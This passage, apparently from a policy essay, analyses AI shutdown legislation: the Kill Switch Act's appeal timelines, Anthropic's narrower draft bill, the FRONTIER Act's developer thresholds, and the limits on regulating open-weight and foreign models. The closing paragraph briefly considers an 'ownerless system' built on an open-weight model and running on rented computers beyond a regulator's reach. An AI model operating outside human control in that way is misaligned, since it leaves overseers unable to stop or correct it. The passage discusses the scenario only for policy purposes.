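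Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power in a draft bill. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model's release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Officials would have less room to abuse this power, but they would have to prove that a model nobody has used yet poses an imminent risk of catastrophe. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is today.

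A company that receives an order under the Kill Switch Act has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the request does not suspend the order. The department has five days to answer, and if it does not, the request is denied. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. This is harsh on a company whose main product is offline, but probably constitutional. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop a mine immediately, before any hearing, when it posed an imminent danger to the public. Mining companies could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to respond within five days.

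But the mining law required a danger that was still present, whereas the AI bill requires only that an incident has occurred and sets no end date for an order. A better version would let an order lapse after 30 days unless a judge extended it. Shutting down a model can also hurt its users, such as a hospital that relies on it. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the possibility of switching to a backup system.

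The bills' thresholds also leave gaps. The FRONTIER Act's July text defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on research but sold nothing would not qualify, even though it would have no customers to notice when something went wrong. The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the rules to smaller developers if dangerous models became cheaper to train. The Kill Switch Act handles this better, because the department must update the Act's definitions every year.

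Foreign developers and open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, are the hardest to reach. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu accepts that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He says people can change whatever they like once a company has published one, so there is little point in working with the company to fix it. The same article mentions Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that is quickly catching up with American ones. An American regulator could not shut down copies already downloaded, and it would struggle to collect a fine in Beijing. For an ownerless system built on such a model, the remaining options are to find and seize the computers it uses, or to ask companies that rent out computers to look for it. The Kill Switch Act does not require companies that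 merely rent out computers to look.
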